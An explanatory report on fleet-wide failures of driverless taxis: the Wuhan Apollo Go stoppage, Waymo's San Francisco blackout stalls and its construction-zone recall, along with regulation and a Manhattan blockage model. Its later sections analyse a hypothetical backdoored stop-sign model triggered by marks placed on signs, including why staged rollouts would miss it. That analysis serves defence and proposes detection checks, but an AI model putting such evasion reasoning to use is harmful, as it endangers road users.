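Two United Nations regulations, adopted in 2020, require some of these practices in the countries that apply them. Under Regulation 155, a carmaker must show an approval authority that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including those from its suppliers and servers. Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to protect updates from tampering and keep a record of the software in each type of vehicle. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state. In the European Union, both have applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

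China has two mandatory national standards on the same subjects, GB 44495 for cybersecurity and GB 44496 for software updates. They have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

The United States relies more on action after a problem appears. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator's 2022 cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. Companies must recall cars with a safety defect, even if they can repair them over the air, as Waymo did with more than 1,200 taxis in 2025. A 2025 Commerce Department rule bans certain software linked to China or Russia from connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. Like a signature, this rule deals with where software comes from, so it would not stop a backdoor that reached an American company through poisoned data.

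Bhattacharjee and Shi note that some authorities want to approve critical updates in advance. Advance approval would make it harder to send a harmful update to a whole fleet in one night, but it would also delay repairs. If a flaw causes one failure a day across a fleet, each day of waiting for approval means one more failure.

The UN regulations require carmakers to assess risks and test their protections, but they do not prescribe a test for backdoors in a neural network. An authority could create such a test by having an independent team secretly plant backdoors in some of the models trained with a copy of a company's training process. The company would then have to identify the compromised models. If it could not, its checks would be little evidence that the model in its cars is clean.

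## What happens when a whole fleet fails at once?

No known attack has hit a whole fleet of driverless taxis, but faults and accidents have had some of the effects such an attack would have. In Wuhan, about 100 taxis stopped in traffic one evening. In San Francisco, a power cut left taxis stopped at dark junctions, waiting for remote staff to answer. Waymo's taxis in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area shared a flaw that sent a few cars at a time into closed freeway lanes, though it never stopped the fleet.

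### One evening in Wuhan

Apollo Go, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, is China's largest driverless-taxi service, and Wuhan was one of its main testing grounds. On 31 March 2026 its cars began to stop in the middle of the city's roads. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning they reported no injuries and said the suspected cause was a "system failure".

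A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100, on the second and third ring roads and other main routes, and reports several rear-end collisions.

Some passengers got out within minutes, while others waited far longer. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on a raised section of the Third Ring Road. A trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after half an hour an automatic message in the car mentioned a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by.

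Another passenger, quoted by FintecDaily (2026), felt the car stutter as it set off. It turned a corner and stopped, and the screen showed a message that help would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached a person, who said the network had failed. The passenger then walked away. A third passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system cut off each call. According to a later ifeng report, this passenger called the service line more than 20 times before anyone answered.

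### A cause that Baidu has not published

The Chinese press mostly blames a lost connection. According to ifeng, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were. The article gives no source for this. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together.

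The passengers' accounts fit this explanation. One reached customer service from inside the car within seconds, so the mobile network was probably working there, and the fault may have been in the servers. Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway once its SOS system responded, so it could evidently still drive by then, and a mechanical fault does not explain why it had stopped in the traffic lane. Neither detail explains why the servers would have failed. A programming error, a faulty update or an intruder could each have had the same effect.

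In April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish their findings. By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not explained the failure or its repairs. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, came closest to an explanation on an earnings call in May. In his prepared remarks, he mentioned "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not name Wuhan, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

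The lack of a published cause also affects other companies, which have to guess what to check in their own systems. If they knew that the cause was, for example, a server that every car had to reach every few seconds, they could check for the same dependence.

### The permit freeze and a draft standard

The outage soon affected companies whose cars had not failed. China stopped issuing new licences for level 4 cars, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Without new licences, companies could not add taxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities. Three government agencies met officials from cities with driverless cars and told local governments to review safety. Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, kept their existing services running.

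The review ended in late June, and The Star reported that some cities were issuing licences again by late July. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

Apollo Go returned to Wuhan more slowly. In early August, about four months after the outage, people could call its cars in three districts away from the centre. In one of them, Caidian, users ordered cars but waited a long time without getting one. In November, local officials described road tests in another of the three districts as preparation for a commercial return in stages, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), an article on whether Baidu can repeat its Wuhan business elsewhere. Some areas had already reopened, according to the same article, so it is unclear how much of the service was commercial by then.

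China is also preparing a mandatory safety standard for automated driving. Its drafters completed the version for final approval on 16 June. According to ifeng, it requires a car to respond reasonably using its own onboard system when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would rule out a design that only hands the problem to remote staff. The standard might still allow a car to stop in its lane, as happened in Wuhan, because the car does this by itself. That depends largely on whether inspectors consider stopping a reasonable response on a ring road.

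### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a surge of these requests, and cars waited at junctions for answers.

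Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to fetch it after the rest. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic.

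SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a county transport agency's summary of a public hearing, wrongly describes that total as over 1,500 stalled taxis. Waymo had only 829 taxis in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The total also counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic.

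City records give a better idea of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. In seven incidents, driverless cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency thinks these figures are too low because its staff put their normal duties ahead of record-keeping.

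Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. So the surge overwhelmed the staff who answered the city's calls as well as those who answered the cars.

The backlog does not explain why firefighters found a Waymo car blocking the road when they reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending a service does not clear the streets at once, because the cars still have to get off the road.

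### Why a rule can work until the fleet grows

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and found that they worked in smaller outages. To see why the same rule can fail later, suppose 800 cars share remote staff who can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request every 80 minutes, so the fleet sends 10 a minute and the staff keep up easily.

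In a blackout, each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes. With all 800 cars moving at first, that is 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can answer, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars are standing still and the 400 still moving send only 20 requests a minute. Each stopped car waits 20 minutes on average.

The staff could just keep up with a fleet of 400 cars in the same blackout. With 1,600 cars, still only 400 would be moving, and the other 1,200 would be stopped at junctions for an hour each. The staff's capacity limits how many cars can keep moving, so every car added beyond that number joins the queue.

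Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the San Francisco stoppage an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should control how companies use remote assistance. The example supports both views, since the only fault in its cars is a shared rule for asking for help.

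Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These changes should help in another power cut, but the next surge could have a different cause, such as smoke or a damaged road.

### Thirteen entries into closed lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because, under some conditions, they could enter freeway roadworks and drive through at speed. The software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's report to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), estimates that all the recalled cars had the defect.

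On 11 April one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a work zone. Five did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. A passenger in one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merging lanes. The recall report mentions no crash or injury in these 13 events.

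Every car had the flaw, but it showed only when a car met a certain kind of roadworks. The 3,871 cars had thirteen entries in five weeks, or about one for every 300 cars. Twelve of the thirteen fell on two days, so the fleet would have looked sound on most days. One might expect this clustering if several cars met the same closure before anyone reacted. An altered sign would probably produce the same pattern.

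Fixing this kind of fault can take several attempts. The measures after the Phoenix events dealt with closures that road authorities had planned, but they did not stop cars from entering between cones a month later. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways much sooner than it could repair the model. It began sending out new software on 16 June and had it on every driverless car by 29 June, 79 days after the first event.

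Waymo had found other faults shared across its fleet in the same way. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) counts the construction-zone recall as Waymo's sixth, after others for driving into flooded roads, illegal behaviour around school buses, and low-speed collisions with gates, chains and telephone poles.

### How many stopped cars block a city

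In the 2019 simulation by Vivek and colleagues, Manhattan's street network broke up when about 13 hacked cars per kilometre of lane had stopped. To reach that figure, they first modelled traffic on a three-lane loop. Each simulated driver sped up towards a preferred speed, braked as the gap ahead shrank, and changed lanes if this helped the driver and the neighbouring cars. After 100 simulated seconds, the program stopped randomly chosen cars.

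The simulations ranged from almost empty roads to bumper-to-bumper traffic, and from no frozen cars to all of them frozen. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the simulations, but that isn't a forecast, because they included many extreme cases. The more useful result was that blockage depended on how many cars were frozen per kilometre, and hardly at all on how many others were still moving.

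This suggested a matter of geometry, which Vivek and colleagues put into a formula. On a road of length L with ℓ lanes and ρ stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the chance of a complete blockage is

P = 1 − [1 − q^(ℓ−1)]^((ρL)^ℓ), where q = (s/L)(2 − s/L).

Here s is the 14-metre gap that a car needs to weave between two stopped ones, and q is the chance that two cars placed at random in neighbouring lanes are closer than that. Blocking ℓ lanes takes ℓ − 1 such pairs in a row, which gives q^(ℓ−1). There are (ρL)^ℓ ways to pick one stopped car from each lane, and P is the chance that at least one of these combinations blocks the road. For one kilometre of road, the formula gives these results:

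| Stopped cars per km of lane | One lane | Two lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 100% | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 100% | 99% | 82% |

The researchers then took a street map of Manhattan and randomly marked each street as open or blocked, using the probability of a blockage from the formula. With up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off, and people could still reach hospitals and fire stations from nearly everywhere. Above 20, almost every street was blocked. The critical density of 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane is about 30 per cent of all cars in medium traffic.

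The formula closely matched the simulations and the positions of real cars in an American government dataset. But it assumes that cars stop at random places along each road. Driverless taxis may instead bunch together at dark junctions, busy pick-up points or depots. A quarter of the incidents in San Francisco's records involved more than one driverless car. Two taxis side by side can block a two-lane street even if the city has very few of them.

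The real outages also caused harm far below the critical density. If Wuhan's 100 cars had been spread over 100 kilometres of road with three lanes each way, there would have been one for every six kilometres of lane, or about an eightieth of the Manhattan threshold. Yet the outage still caused traffic jams and rear-end collisions. Vivek and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary jams can build up behind a few stopped cars long before a road is fully blocked. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), a follow-up study, found that such jams spread from one street to the next in simulated grids. So although the threshold is a good guide to when blocked roads will cut parts of a city off from each other, it doesn't reliably show when traffic will delay an ambulance.

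### A tampered sign model in 4,000 cars

A compromised model could make cars miss stop signs rather than bring the cars to a halt. Suppose an attacker slips a tampered sign model into a company's update, and the company sends it to 40 of its 4,000 cars for a week before releasing it to all of them. If each car passes 100 stop signs a day, the first 40 cars pass 28,000 signs that week, and the full fleet then passes 400,000 a day.

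| The model misreads | Expected misreadings in the first week, 40 cars | Expected misreadings per day, 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Every stop sign | 28,000 | 400,000 |
| One stop sign in 1,000 | 28 | 400 |
| Signs with a mark found on one in a million | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Signs with a mark that nobody has yet put up | 0 | 0 |

A fault at every stop sign would be noticeable almost at once, because the 40 cars would miss nearly three signs a minute. The cars' software can record a mismatch whenever the model misses a stop sign that is on the map, so the company would notice the fault even without a crash and should withdraw the update long before the week is over.

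The company could also catch the fault if it caused one miss per 1,000 signs, as long as engineers knew the old model's miss rate. If the old model already missed one sign in 1,000 and the tampering added another, they would expect 28 misses in the week and find about 56. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a difference.

With the rare mark, there is a 97 per cent chance that nothing would go wrong in the first 40 cars. After the full release, the fleet would misread a sign about once every two and a half days, and each case would look like an ordinary mistake.

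An attacker who has not yet put the mark on any sign can choose when the failures begin. Suppose someone marks stop signs at 20 junctions overnight, 50 of the company's cars pass each one daily, and the model responds to the mark 90 per cent of the time. The model will misread a stop sign 900 times on the first day. If maps and other checks correct 95 per cent of those errors, cars will still run a stop sign 45 times.

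Those 900 misreadings are 0.2 per cent of the stop signs the fleet passes in a day, so a fleet-wide average would barely change. But at the marked junctions, nearly every car's reading would differ from the map. A company that looks for several mismatches at one place could raise an alarm after the first three or four cars. This method would not detect marks on temporary signs, because those signs are not on the map.

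### When stopping is the danger

A company that discovers such a model has to decide what to do with 4,000 cars that are carrying passengers. The obvious response is to order them all to stop. If they stopped where they were, the result would resemble what happened in Wuhan, but with 40 times as many cars, probably spread over several cities.

An industry source quoted by FintecDaily described the Wuhan stops as a deliberate safety measure, probably triggered when the cars' self-checks found a problem. A car that can't reliably interpret its surroundings does less harm by stopping than by driving on, as long as other traffic can get round it and someone soon comes to help. Those conditions usually hold when one car stops, but when hundreds stop at once, they block the way round each other and wait for the same few people to help.

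Suppose a company has ten crews, and each needs half an hour to remove a stopped car. If 100 cars stop on 100 different days, each stands in the road for half an hour. If they all stop at once one evening, the last crew finishes after five hours, and the average car stands there for two and three-quarter hours, more than five times as long, even before counting the jams that slow the crews down.

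The harm from running stop signs grows in proportion to the number of signs missed. If one missed stop in 1,000 leads to a crash, then 1,000 missed stops cause one crash on average, whether they happen on one day or over a year. Each missed stop is far more likely to kill someone than a taxi standing still on a quiet street, so for a handful of cars, stopping is clearly better. For a whole fleet the comparison is closer, because the harm from stopped cars grows faster than their number. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to the worst case, an earthquake, flood or fire in which hundreds of stopped taxis could be in the way.

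A car can often do better than stop in its lane. Zhu argued that the Wuhan cars should have pulled over. If they had lost only their connection, their cameras and driving software should have been able to manage that. In San Francisco, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding them all to the traffic at once.

When a model is compromised, pulling over is harder to trust, because the software that would steer the car to the kerb may be compromised too. In the example, only the sign model is tampered with, so the cars could avoid the marked junctions, go back to the previous model, or drive slowly to the nearest parking place, relying on the map for stop signs. If the tampering might extend to the driving model, a car would need a separate backup system that can at least leave the traffic lane. Without one, stopping at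 once may be the least bad choice, even for hundreds of cars.

San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in joint exercises with the city. Waymo had told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed to be addressed in those proceedings. The city has the stronger argument, because the confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages, and those were little guide to how it would work with 829 cars.
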